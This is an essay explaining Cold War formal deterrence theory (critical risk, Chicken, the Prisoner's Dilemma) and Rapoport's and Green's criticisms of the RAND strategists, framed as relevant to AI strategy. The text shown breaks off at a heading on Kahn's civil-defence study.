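# Cold War critics of formal deterrence theory and the lessons for AI strategy

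## What deterrence theorists claimed and how their tools worked

Formal deterrence theory, developed mostly in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, tried to derive conclusions about nuclear war from explicit models of rational choice. The idea of preventing an attack by making attackers expect to lose more than they would gain is much older, but the method was new. Civilian analysts used tools from game theory, economics and wartime operational research to advise the United States government on which weapons to buy, where to base them and what to threaten. Critics, among them the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport and the political scientist Philip Green, replied that the work's rigor was partly or wholly illusory. The dispute matters again because people who reason about advanced AI now build similar models of racing and deterrence between states, and assign probabilities to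 events that have no precedent.

Many of these strategists worked at or near the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. *American Heritage* traces RAND's origins to the military planning rooms of the Second World War, and RAND did much of its early work for the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter came to strategy from mathematical logic, Herman Kahn from physics and Daniel Ellsberg from economics. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, wanted strategy to become a discipline modelled on economics, as Betts recalls in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which even Green thought perhaps the most respected treatise in the field. Morton Kaplan and Glenn Snyder, both political scientists, wrote about deterrence for academics.

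The deterrence theorists relied in all their writing on the distinction between a first strike, which is an attack meant to disarm the enemy, and a second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive one. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, credit Wohlstetter and his immediate colleagues with introducing it. The distinction implies that a government should count the forces that would survive a first strike. The editor who reprinted Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) wrote that deterrence rests not "on what we have, but on what we would have left". For example, a thousand bombers parked on a few airfields that the enemy can destroy in a morning may deter less than a hundred that he cannot find.

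### The payoff matrix

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table with a row for each of one player's options and a column for each of the other's. Each cell holds numbers for what each player gets if the players choose that combination.

The simplest case is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A column from the American Mathematical Society gives an example in which two players, R and C, each write H or T. If both write H, C pays R a dollar; if both write T, R pays C a dollar; otherwise neither pays. R should write H, since R will then either win a dollar or break even, and C should write T for the same reason. Neither can do better by changing their choice alone, and mathematicians call this outcome a saddle point. Many zero-sum games lack one, but John von Neumann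 proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has a solution if the players may choose at random between their options. For these games, then, each player's best strategy can be worked out mathematically.

The strategists knew that nuclear war is not a game of pure conflict. Schelling wrote that pure conflict is a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and hardly anywhere else. Most international conflicts are mixed-motive games, also called variable-sum or non-zero-sum games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The table below shows such a game in the form Ellsberg used in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960, RAND paper P-2183). The numbers are invented for illustration, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

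| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| **United States strikes** | −60, −100 | (no entry) |

Ellsberg needs no figure for the fourth cell, because he treats whoever strikes as getting the first-strike result. Both governments do best if both wait, so they have a strong common interest. But a government that was sure of being attacked would rather strike first (−60) than be struck (−100). Whether a government should wait therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, which can't be calculated from the table alone. Other mixed-motive games pose a harder problem, notably the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

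### Expected utility and the critical risk

The theorists filled their matrices with utilities because dollars could not adequately measure the loss of a city. A utility is a number for how much a decision-maker values an outcome, on a scale that allows values to be averaged, weighted by probability. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct such a scale from choices between gambles. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best, an outcome has a utility of 70 if a government would just as soon accept it for certain as take a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are not.

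The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In this theory, a rational decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are subjective, meaning they are the decision-maker's own estimates and may differ from the true odds.

A deterrence calculation needs only four quantities. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the victim does not retaliate, loses *L* if the victim does, and gets *S* by staying put. Let *p* be the probability the attacker assigns to retaliation. Attacking then has an expected utility of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. The attacker attacks when this exceeds *S*, and rearranging gives the condition

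*p* < (*G* − *S*) / (*G* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the probability of retaliation above which attacking is worse for the attacker than not attacking. With *G* = 10, *S* = 0 and *L* = 90, it is 10/100, or 10%. If *L* rises to 990, it drops to 10/1,000, or 1%. This arithmetic underlies an idea that guided much of the nuclear age, that a threat of terrible enough punishment may deter an enemy who mostly disbelieves it.

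The value of staying put, *S*, gets less attention than it should. If *G* stays at 10 and *L* at 90, but *S* falls to −40 because the would-be attacker is losing a smaller war or faces an uprising at home, the critical risk jumps to 50/100. The threat must then seem 50% likely to be carried out, when 10% would have been enough before. Ellsberg lists such setbacks among the developments that could undo deterrence without any change in either side's missiles.

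The formula takes *p* as given. *p* combines the chance that enough weapons survive the attack with the chance that the victim's government would then use them. If the attacker puts the first at 80% and the second at 50%, *p* is 40%. The second chance is more problematic, because retaliation would no longer save anything by then. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in 1959, describes ways to make a costly threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, leaving the threatened side unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. Ellsberg concluded that doing this successfully was an art that lay outside logic.

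In *The Crude Analysis*, Ellsberg uses "critical risk" to mean how likely the Soviet leaders would have to think an American first strike was before they preferred to strike first themselves. This is a different probability from the one in the calculation above, where the attacker acts from greed rather than fear. In the table, if the Soviet leaders wait, they lose 100 if the Americans attack and nothing otherwise. If they strike first, they lose 60 in either case, including the damage from retaliation. They are indifferent when the chance of an American attack is 60/100, so the critical risk is 60%.

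He then applies the idea to a proposal then under consideration, to station unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The usual test was only whether they would make a first strike worse for the Soviet Union, and by that test they help a little. But they would be easy to destroy on the ground and devastating if fired first, so they would also make being struck much worse for the Soviet Union. Suppose the Soviet payoff from striking first falls from −60 to −62 and the payoff from being struck falls from −100 to −155. The threshold drops from 60% to 40%, so a less alarming radar reading could now lead Soviet leaders to start a war. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles raise the threshold, because an attacker cannot easily find them and their presence makes striking first nearly as bad as being struck. If those payoffs are −90 and −100, the threshold is 90%. This seems to be a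 real result, because someone who used only the usual test would have approved the European missiles without considering how much worse they made being struck.

### Systems analysis

Systems analysis compares whole alternative military systems by cost and effectiveness under stated assumptions about the future. It grew out of wartime questions such as which formation bombers should fly on raids deep into Germany. Hitch (1955) explains in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* that this question was easy because the planes, bombs, targets and German defences were fixed, and the obvious test of success was losing as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction.

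After the war, the RAND economist Charles Hitch and his colleagues had to answer questions about military forces as much as fifteen years in the future. Hitch held that an analysis needs an objective, a set of alternative systems for reaching it, the cost of each system, a mathematical model connecting them, and a criterion for choosing. Over a long period, everything that wartime analysts had treated as fixed becomes variable. Ten factors with four possible values each produce more than a million combinations. The analyst can't just use a best guess for every factor, because if each of ten guesses has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is well under 1%.

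Hitch's remedy was to look for systems that do tolerably in many futures. If a bomber force works well from overseas bases but fails without them, the analyst tries to devise one that normally uses the bases but can refuel in the air if the allies withdraw them. If he can't, he works out what insurance against losing the bases would cost and leaves the choice to the Air Force. Analysts must also cut the million cases down to a manageable few before any computing starts, and Hitch admitted that they did this "for the most part by sheer judgment". He thought this step was where most of the failed analyses went wrong.

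Systems analysis was less closely tied to the other two tools than the critics sometimes supposed. Hitch thought game theory was in its infancy outside the two-person zero-sum case, and doubted that anyone could often assign objective utilities to the outcomes of a war. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, wrote that studies of his kind had made "little or no use of game theory". They used a great deal of arithmetic and many facts about aircraft and bases, as his own study of where to put American bombers did. Objections to matrices and utilities may therefore not apply to a good systems analysis, though an objection to arbitrary assumptions could invalidate it.

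### How much rigor they claimed

The strategists did invoke science. Green's *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* quotes Wohlstetter as saying that systems analysis applies "the method of science to the analysis of political-military strategic alternatives". Hitch had used much the same language in 1955, though he added in the same sentence that the problems were "not particularly appropriate" for scientific method and that no truly academic researcher would have picked them. Such language can mean at least three things, and much of the later argument was misdirected because the two sides had different meanings in mind.

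The most modest claim is that the tools supply a vocabulary for clear thinking. Ellsberg claims little more than this. He calls his framework "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions", and argues that officials who reject such models as too simple then decide by cruder ones that they never write down. Wohlstetter similarly argues in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) that people complain about the assumptions in systems analyses because those assumptions are visible. He also warns that skill in building models no more makes a good analysis than good penmanship makes a good novel. There is some evidence that the vocabulary did help people think. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a defence minister in Britain's post-war Labour government. Strachey told him that he had thought of hostility and common interest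 as separate things, and had not grasped that a single conflict could be non-zero-sum until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

A stronger claim is that the theory's conclusions follow necessarily from its assumptions. The critical-risk formula is a deduction of this kind. Schelling wanted a deductive theory, and he adopted the premise of rational behaviour because it was "a productive one" for building theory. He said that it was not evidently the premise closest to the truth, and that how well the results fitted real governments would have to be judged later. Kaplan signalled the same deductive ambition in the title of his article, "The Calculus of Nuclear Deterrence". That ambition lasted well beyond the 1960s. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who wrote in 1989 that the theory's power was "conceptual, not mathematical"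 and came from its logical consistency with a few first principles.

Almost none of the deterrence theorists claimed to have tested knowledge of how states behave. Schelling complained that deterrence had no scientific literature comparable to those on inflation or smog, and Betts observes that theories of nuclear deterrence multiplied in the early Cold War while empirical studies of war lagged. Wohlstetter did claim tested knowledge, but chiefly of technology, costs and operations. By his own account, such analyses worked best where hardware dominated the result and worst where morale, training and terrain did. Knowing what a missile will do to an airfield is far from knowing what a frightened government will do with a missile. Kahn is the hardest to classify. He offered numerical findings about how a nuclear war and the recovery from it would go, so Green treats him as the best-known case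 of someone passing off deterrence doctrine as science.

Green complained that the literature as a whole implied the strongest reading without stating it. He thought a casual reader would come away believing that expert opinion had settled the matter in favour of nuclear deterrence, and that anyone who disagreed was biased or ignorant. The strategists' own disagreements make that impression hard to justify. Kahn argued that the United States should be able to threaten a first strike in response to grave provocations short of an all-out attack, a policy he called Type II deterrence. Ellsberg rejects this policy in a footnote to *The Crude Analysis* and points out that making an American first strike more attractive would make it harder to deter a Soviet one.

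## Rapoport's case against strategic game theory

Anatol Rapoport knew the mathematics better than most of the strategists he criticised. According to Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, he emigrated from Russia to Chicago as a boy, studied piano in Vienna, and began his career as a concert pianist before taking a doctorate in mathematics in 1941. He spent part of the war in Alaska as a liaison officer to Soviet pilots who had come to collect American planes. After the war he worked in mathematical biology, and he turned to the study of conflict and war at the University of Michigan, which he joined in 1955. *Explaining the Long Peace* lists Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with von Neumann, among the other leading game theorists who joined the backlash against the strategists' work.

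Rapoport made his case mainly in two books. *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) sorts conflicts into the three kinds in its title. In a fight, the parties react to each other without much planning. In a game, each side plans rationally, within rules, to reach fixed goals. In a debate, each side tries to change how the other thinks. *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) criticises theories of rational decision, then the strategists' use of them, and ends with a plea for understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union. Much of his complaint is that the strategists analysed the Cold War as a game when parts of it were a fight and it badly needed to become a debate.

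Rapoport did not want to abandon game theory. He argued in *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory*, a 1962 article in Scientific American, that it could not solve human conflicts but could teach people what they would have to do to solve them rationally. He added that knowing the theory does not make anyone a better card player, businessman or military strategist. The psychologist D. W. Harding reviewed several of Rapoport's books in The New York Review of Books in 1970 and quoted him as finding "severe and, in our opinion, insuperable limitations" in game theory as a guide to decisions in conflict. Rapoport also thought that inflated hopes for the theory came from the military and its fringes, and that real game theorists avoided such hopes.

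### Utilities for the end of a country

A strategist who fills in a payoff matrix needs a utility for every outcome, including the destruction of his country. Rapoport asked where such numbers could come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method derives them from choices between gambles, which works fairly well for small stakes. An experimenter can offer someone either five dollars or a lottery ticket, see which he takes, and adjust the odds until he has no preference. Nobody can offer a president a 3% chance of losing every large American city. The analyst can only ask him what he would choose or, more often, imagine asking him, and the answer is a guess about a choice no one has faced.

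Small errors in such a guess matter a great deal. Suppose two officials have to place the status quo on a scale from 0, for nuclear devastation, to 100, for a completely successful attack. One says he would give up peace only for a 99% chance of success, and the other says 99.9%. Their answers differ by less than one percentage point, but the first would accept a 1% chance of devastation and the second only a 0.1% chance, a tenfold difference in risk.

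The example also shows that the calculation may add little. With only three outcomes, the first official's answer of 99% already means that he would attack if the chance of retaliation were below 1%, so computing his critical risk from his utility gives the analyst no new information. The method becomes informative when there are more outcomes, because the analyst can check whether an official's choices in one case are consistent with his choices in another.

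It is also unclear whose utilities the matrix contains. They could belong to the president, the cabinet, the generals or the roughly 180 million American citizens, who would suffer most of the deaths in a war. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale provides no way to add their preferences together, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary for each person. The American analyst also has to supply the Soviet leaders' utilities for the other half of the matrix, without being able to question them.

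Harding thought that rough approximations were possible, but he warned that the roughness "may be lost to sight in the exactness of the resulting figures". This seems to describe the damage about right. Some of the strategists' results need only rough figures. Ellsberg's warning about unprotected missiles in Europe holds whenever the missiles worsen the Soviet Union's payoff from being struck by a larger proportion than they worsen its payoff from striking first. He would have needed exact utilities for catastrophe to say that the threshold was 40% rather than 45%, but he had no use for that precision. Hitch, a leading systems analyst, had similar doubts about utilities, so Rapoport was partly pressing a point that Hitch had already conceded.

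### Probabilities without a record

Rapoport argued that a probability of nuclear war can't mean what an insurer's probability of a house fire means, because there is no record of nuclear wars between superpowers to base it on. An insurer who says that a house has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year has records of thousands of similar houses.

The strategists could reply that expected-utility theory needs only subjective probabilities, and a person can have a degree of belief about something that has never happened. But the rules of probability require only that a person's estimates be consistent with each other. Someone who gives war a 2% chance must give peace 98%, but 20% and 80% would be just as consistent.

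Experience settles such differences very slowly when the events are rare. Suppose one adviser thinks that each serious crisis has a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war and another thinks 20%. A crisis then passes without war. The first adviser expected this with probability 0.98 and the second with 0.80, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Ten peaceful crises favour the first by a factor of only about 7.6, which would not convince anyone who began fairly sure that the second was right. The calculation also requires that all ten crises carried the same risk and had no effect on each other, but going through the Cuban missile crisis presumably changed how leaders approached the next one.

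Estimating the likelihood of an attack also differs from estimating fire risk for insurance because the estimate can change the likelihood. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, quotes Rapoport's view that assumptions in natural science do not usually affect the material under study, whereas in behavioural science "they do". If American planners decide that a Soviet attack is likely and put their bombers on alert, Soviet planners may raise their own estimate of an American attack and do the same. Each side can then cite the other's preparations as evidence that its first estimate was correct.

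A strategist could rightly reply that governments have to act anyway, and that someone who refuses to state a probability still behaves as though he had one. But his behaviour implies only a range of probabilities. If the critical risk is 10%, an attacker who holds back must think that retaliation is more than 10% likely, though he might put it at 15% or 60%. Many arguments about deterrence need only a threshold and a judgement about which side of it the estimate falls on, so Rapoport's objection does little to weaken them. It does much more damage to an analysis whose recommendation would change if the figure were 5% instead of 15%, because the analyst has no evidence to distinguish the two.

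### Why zero-sum theory gives definite advice

Rapoport argued that even if his first two objections could be met, and everyone knew the utilities and probabilities, game theory would still often fail to show what to do, because its most impressive results concern zero-sum games.

A small military example shows why those results are so strong. A defender has one anti-aircraft battery and two airfields, A and B, and the attacker will raid one of them. A raid does 3 units of damage if A is undefended, 1 if B is undefended, and none if the airfield is defended. If the defender always guards the same airfield, the attacker will raid the other. The defender's best plan is to choose at random, guarding A three-quarters of the time. The expected damage is then ¼ × 3 for a raid on A and ¾ × 1 for a raid on B, both of which equal 0.75. The attacker's best plan is also to choose at random, raiding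 A only a quarter of the time, which guarantees him the same expected damage whichever airfield is defended.

The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker thinks. He can even announce his odds, and as long as he keeps each night's choice secret, he will lose no more than 0.75 on average. He may lose less if the attacker is stupid. Preparing for the worst is therefore rational, and if two rational opponents both do it, neither will have reason to regret his strategy.

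This no longer works once the players share some interests. Simpson gives the payoffs for the game of Chicken that Rapoport used in his lectures. Two drivers, Sam and Ivan, speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face.

| | Ivan swerves | Ivan drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam swerves** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Sam drives straight** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If Sam is cautious, he compares the worst outcome of each choice and swerves, since −10 is better than −100. If Ivan reasons the same way, both get 1. But if Sam expects Ivan to be cautious, Sam should drive straight and get 10. The cautious plan stops being best once a player knows the other will follow it, which never happens with the solution of a zero-sum game.

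The usual alternative is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only his own. Chicken has three, and Sam can't work out from the mathematics which one he is in. In one, Sam swerves and Ivan drives straight, and in another the roles are reversed. In the third, both choose at random and drive straight one time in eleven. They then crash on average once in 121 games, and each has an expected payoff of 0, which is worse than the 1 that each would get if both swerved.

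Kahn discussed how Sam could settle the matter by tearing off his steering wheel and throwing it out of the window where Ivan can see. The tactic works well unless Ivan does the same. Simpson quotes Rapoport's comment that in the global version "it is not only the two imbeciles' lives" that are at stake.

Schelling had largely accepted the technical point before *Strategy and Conscience* appeared. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, points to Schelling's statement in *The Strategy of Conflict* that "some essential part of the study of mixed-motive games is necessarily empirical". Schelling thought that even the principles of playing such games well could not come from axioms alone, and that rational players who ignored formal theory might do better than it predicted. He also complained that game theory was "badly underdeveloped from the experimental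 side".

Schelling and Rapoport drew different lessons from the same gap in game theory. Schelling tried to fill it by studying threats, promises, precedents and other things that help players guess each other's choices. Rapoport, reviewing Schelling's book, wrote that it should not count as a contribution to game theory as game theorists understood the subject, and described it as an attempt to link the theory with other ideas to get more determinate advice. This judgment was fair and not especially hostile. But if the advice depends mostly on those other ideas, it has only as much authority as they do, and a theorem about zero-sum games can't add to that authority.

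### The arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma

Rapoport thought the Prisoner's Dilemma was more disturbing than Chicken because it has exactly one solution, whereas Chicken has too many. A description of *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), which Rapoport wrote with his colleague Albert Chammah, gives a simple set of payoffs for the two prisoners. The same payoffs apply equally well to two governments that must each decide whether to arm or disarm without knowing the other's decision.

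| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States disarms** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **United States arms** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the Soviet Union disarms, the United States gets 2 by arming and 1 by disarming. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets −1 by arming and −2 by disarming. Arming is better in both cases, so the American government does not need to estimate what the Soviet government will do. If *q* is the probability that the Soviet Union disarms, arming has an expected utility of 3*q* − 1 and disarming has 3*q* − 2, so arming is better by 1 for any *q*. The same holds for the Soviet government, so both arm and each gets −1, although each would get 1 if both disarmed.

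Rapoport's example doesn't depend on the exact figures, only on each government preferring being armed alone to mutual disarmament, mutual disarmament to an arms race, and an arms race to being disarmed alone. His objection about measuring utilities therefore applies to the calculations he was attacking but not to his own example.

Better information would not help either, because a government that was certain of the other's good faith would still gain by arming. A treaty helps only if it changes the payoffs. Suppose that inspectors will catch a government that arms secretly, and that penalties reduce its payoff for arming alone from 2 to 0. Disarming is then the best reply to disarmament, though arming is still the best reply to arming. The expected utilities become 3*q* − 2 for disarming and *q* − 1 for arming, so a government should disarm if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely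 to do so. With inspection, the governments still face the difficult problem of trusting each other to disarm, but both would want to keep to an agreement to do so.

Rapoport drew a more radical conclusion. He and Chammah wrote, in a passage Simpson quotes, that the paradox "forces a re-examination of our concept of rational decision". They thought that a concept of rationality that makes perfect sense in zero-sum games makes questionable sense outside them. Rapoport distinguished individual rationality, which requires each player to arm, from collective rationality, which requires both to disarm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle illustrates this sort of conflict between individual and group rationality.

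Rapoport also argued that a rational player could cooperate even in a game played once. Since the two players are in identical positions, he reasoned, whatever is rational for one must be rational for the other. They will therefore make the same choice, and both prefer mutual disarmament to mutual armament. He later connected this with Kant's principle that one should act as one would wish everyone to act. The argument has attracted many people but convinced few game theorists. That two rational players will choose alike does not mean that one player's choice causes the other's, and if it doesn't, each still does better by arming.

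Morton Davis, a mathematician at City College in New York, raised a different objection, which Harding quotes in their 1970 exchange in the letters pages of the *New York Review*. Davis said that the argument appeals to the players' social nature. But if a player cares as much about his partner's payoff as about his own, "the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma", and if each cares only about his own payoff, their social nature is irrelevant.

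We can check this with the arms-race table. Suppose for the moment that the two governments' scales are comparable, and that each government counts the other's gains and losses as well as its own, but gives them a weight *w*. Mutual disarmament is then worth 1 + *w* to each, and arming against a disarmed opponent is worth 2 − 2*w*. If *w* is more than 1/3, disarming is the better reply to both disarmament and arming, so the dilemma disappears once each government cares about the other slightly more than a third as much as about itself. If *w* is −1, each government cares only about coming out ahead of the other. The game is then zero-sum, and mutual disarmament is worth no more to either side than an arms race.

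Davis was therefore right about the logic, and Rapoport did not show that individual rationality is incoherent. A player's utilities should already include whatever he cares about, and if they do, the Prisoner's Dilemma gives him no reason to cooperate in a single play. But Rapoport did show that a valid proof that each government should arm is no evidence that either will be better off if both do, and that an adviser who stops at the proof has overlooked the more useful question of how to change the payoffs. The calculation with *w* also supports a criticism of the strategists. An analyst who writes down the figures 2 and −2 has already decided how much each government cares about the other's people, usually without saying so.

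According to Field, von Neumann used the same game to argue for war. He saw the nuclear confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which striking first was the dominant choice, and concluded that the United States should attack at once. Field argues that game theory with selfish players does imply this, and that the long nuclear peace refuted the theory. The first claim seems too strong, because it requires a government to prefer the results of a successful first strike to continued peace. In Ellsberg's matrix, peace is worth more than a first strike, so a selfish government has no reason to attack one that it expects to wait. The absence of war may show that leaders were less selfish than the theory assumed, or equally that von Neumann had the wrong payoffs.

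### What people did when they played

Rapoport and Chammah ran experiments at Michigan between 1962 and 1964 to learn how real people would behave in the dilemma. Two students played for money and could not talk to each other. If both cooperated, both won money from the experimenters. If both defected, both lost some of their own. If only one defected, the defector gained at the other's expense. Each pair played 300 times, and the experimenters varied the payoffs to make defection more or less tempting.

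Strict strategic reasoning implies that players who know how many rounds they will play should never cooperate. In a game of 300 rounds, both should defect in the last because nobody can retaliate afterward. Nothing done in the 299th round can then change what happens in the 300th, so both should defect in the 299th too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. At the stakes in the arms-race table, two players who followed this reasoning would finish with −300 each, while two who cooperated throughout would finish with +300 each.

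Most people did not follow this argument. Harding reports that by the end, more than half of the pairs of men had "locked in" on cooperation. Cooperation typically fell during the early rounds, as first attempts broke down, and recovered later. Most pairs settled into either steady cooperation or steady mutual defection, so the averages don't show how individual pairs behaved. As one would expect, larger rewards for cooperation produced more of it.

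Some players went on cooperating at a loss while their partners exploited them. These "martyrs" sometimes won their partners over, but they failed about two and a half times as often as they succeeded. In other experiments, the partner followed a fixed programme. When the programme cooperated unconditionally, about half of the subjects cooperated in return and about half exploited it throughout. Rapoport was arguing against the arms race, but these findings do not make a good case for unilateral disarmament. A programme that began by cooperating and then copied the subject's previous move got more cooperation. Rapoport later entered this rule, Tit for Tat, in two computer tournaments and won both, although it can never outscore the opponent it is playing.

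The main result has held up well. Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018), in *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, had subjects in Britain play 300 rounds without a break. The early dip in cooperation did not reappear, and cooperation declined only in the last few rounds. They did reproduce the oddest Michigan finding, that pairs of men cooperated almost twice as often as pairs of women, which nobody has satisfactorily explained.

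How much people cooperate also depends on how the experimenter sets up the game. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a RAND paper, compared experiments that found little cooperation with others that found a good deal, and attributed the contradiction to differences in technique. It is therefore risky to apply any particular rate of cooperation to world politics. The experiments still count against the idea that backward reasoning from a known last round predicts behaviour. An arms race resembles them in at least one respect, because governments set military budgets every year and can respond to each other's, but a disarming nuclear strike offers no second round in which to respond.

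### Did the strategists hold a zero-sum theory?

The most damaging reply to Rapoport is that he refuted a theory his opponents did not hold. Harding summarises *Strategy and Conscience* as arguing that the strategists erred by treating international politics as a zero-sum game. Simpson quotes Rapoport still complaining in 1985 of a "fixation on the zero-sum paradigm" among the military.

This description of the leading civilian strategists is wrong. *The Strategy of Conflict* is about mixed-motive games, and Schelling titled a section of it "A Reorientation of Game Theory". Ellsberg's matrices of the same year were not zero-sum, and Lave's paper shows that people at RAND were running experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma before Rapoport and Chammah began theirs. Wohlstetter's studies hardly used game theory.

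The strategists also had ample opportunity to point this out. Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience* in the *American Economic Review* in 1964. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn had helped to found, reviewed it in the December 1965 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where Rapoport replied with *The Sources of Anguish*.

But Rapoport knew that the strategists had noticed the common interest in avoiding war. In *Strategy and Conscience* he wrote that the non-zero-sum aspects of the conflict had "forced themselves on the strategists" since the end of the American nuclear monopoly. He added that statements that no one can win a nuclear war had lately appeared in practically all their writings, "even in the writings purporting to show how such a war can be won". In its most careful form, his charge was that strategists who admitted the game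 was not zero-sum still habitually reasoned in ways that are sound only if it is.

Planning for the worst case is the clearest example. It is the best plan in the airfield game, but it does the most harm in the arms race with inspectors, where inspection has removed every obstacle to disarming except distrust. The worst result of disarming there is −2 and the worst result of arming is −1, so two governments that both plan for the worst will arm and get −1 each. If both disarmed, they would get 1 each and neither would have a reason to cheat.

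This is a better criticism, but it fits some people much more closely than others. It fits planners who judged every weapon by what it would do to the enemy and those who took any Soviet gain to be an American loss. It does not fit Ellsberg, who opposed the missiles in Europe because they would frighten the Soviet leaders, or Schelling, whose concern with arms control came directly from the common interest that Rapoport accused strategists of neglecting. Rapoport's critics would have found him much harder to answer if he had named the habit and the people who had it.

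### Strategy and conscience

Rapoport also had a moral objection, which he explained through chess. In a passage of *Strategy and Conscience* that Kopelman quotes, he wrote, "One cannot play chess if one becomes aware of the pieces as living souls". He added that a player who noticed that the white and black pieces had more in common with each other than with the players would lose all interest in who became champion. The pieces represent the American and Soviet populations, who in this view share an interest in staying alive that they do not share with the players.

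Rapoport argued, roughly, that to think strategically, a person has to take his own side's goals as settled and consider other people only as they affect those goals. Conscience requires him to treat what happens to other people as important in itself, and sometimes to ask whether the goals are worth having. In Rapoport's view, nobody can do both at once, and someone who spends his career thinking strategically will lose the ability to think conscientiously. He granted that the strategists had decent feelings in private life but, according to Harding, thought that a rationality which ignores how people feel about the destruction of human beings is fatally flawed. He also accused strategists of trying to "rehabilitate" war as a normal event among civilised nations, much as eighteenth-century military writers had regarded it.

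Rapoport's claim that strategic thinking is incompatible with conscience is partly psychological, and that part is doubtful. Surgeons have to stop thinking about a patient's family while they operate, and few people would conclude that surgery is incompatible with conscience. Good strategic thinking can even require a kind of sympathy. Ellsberg reached his result about the European missiles by imagining how a radar warning would look to a frightened official in Moscow. But a surgeon works for the patient, who has normally agreed to the operation, while the people in a target city have agreed to nothing, and an analyst may imagine their government's fears in order to threaten them more effectively. Rapoport's point is stronger as a warning about whose interests the analysis leaves out than as a claim about what strategists can feel.

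Davis denied that game theory left out anyone's interests. In his letter to the *New York Review*, he compared the game theorist to the Cheshire cat in *Alice in Wonderland*, who would not tell Alice which road to take until he knew where she wanted to go. The theory takes the players' attitudes as given, and it is "all the same to the theory" whether they are hostile, compassionate or something in between. The calculation with the weight *w* supports his point, since compassion could be entered in the matrix as easily as greed.

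Harding replied that a theory can still conceal moral assumptions "by restricting the range of behavior to which it attends". His example was marriage. He thought that in almost any marriage that lasts without dishonesty, quarrels change what both people want. Game theory does not account for this because it fixes the players' utilities before play begins, and Davis mentioned changing preferences in his own book only as a difficulty. Harding's point comes close to Rapoport's distinction between a game and a debate. If Soviet and American leaders could change what they want, an analysis that holds their aims constant will miss some of the ways the conflict might end, even if its payoffs credit them with kind motives.

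Rapoport's moral argument does not depend on his technical one. Even if someone had measured every utility correctly, estimated the chance of war from good records, and found a unique solution to the game, he would still have objected, for the same reasons, to a plan that saved American cities by killing fifty million Russians. And a person with no moral qualms about nuclear threats should still want to know if the calculations behind them are unsound. But the technical argument does remove a strategist's excuse that he is just reporting the only rational policy. If several policies are rational under the theory, or if the result depends on utilities he made up, the choice is partly his, and he can fairly be asked to defend it on moral grounds.

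Rapoport's expertise in game theory also gave limited support to his own policy views, because the mathematics is independent of them. Harding admired his discussion of Soviet–American relations but observed that game theory "provided no essential intellectual step" towards it, and added that Rapoport never claimed otherwise. A reader could accept all the mathematics in *Strategy and Conscience* and still think that the United States should keep its submarines at sea.

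Rapoport had hoped to keep the two arguments apart. In his memoirs, which Kopelman quotes, he recalled that he tried hard in his first years at Michigan to confine his criticism "to the strategists' own ground", but could not continue once the United States began bombing North Vietnam. In March 1965 he helped to organise the first teach-in, a night of lectures and seminars against the war that drew about 3,000 students. Five years later he moved to Canada because he preferred to live in a small, peaceful country with no ambition to be a major power.

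## Green on Herman Kahn's casualty figures

Rapoport's objections to payoff matrices hardly applied to Herman Kahn, whose best-known work depends on estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill and how fast the survivors would recover. Philip Green attacked those estimates directly in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, published in 1964 in Dissent, a left-wing American quarterly, and followed it with a book, *Deadly Logic* (1966). The article criticises several strategists, but its pages on Kahn are the most concrete because they deal with one identifiable study and its numbers.

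### The civil-defence study

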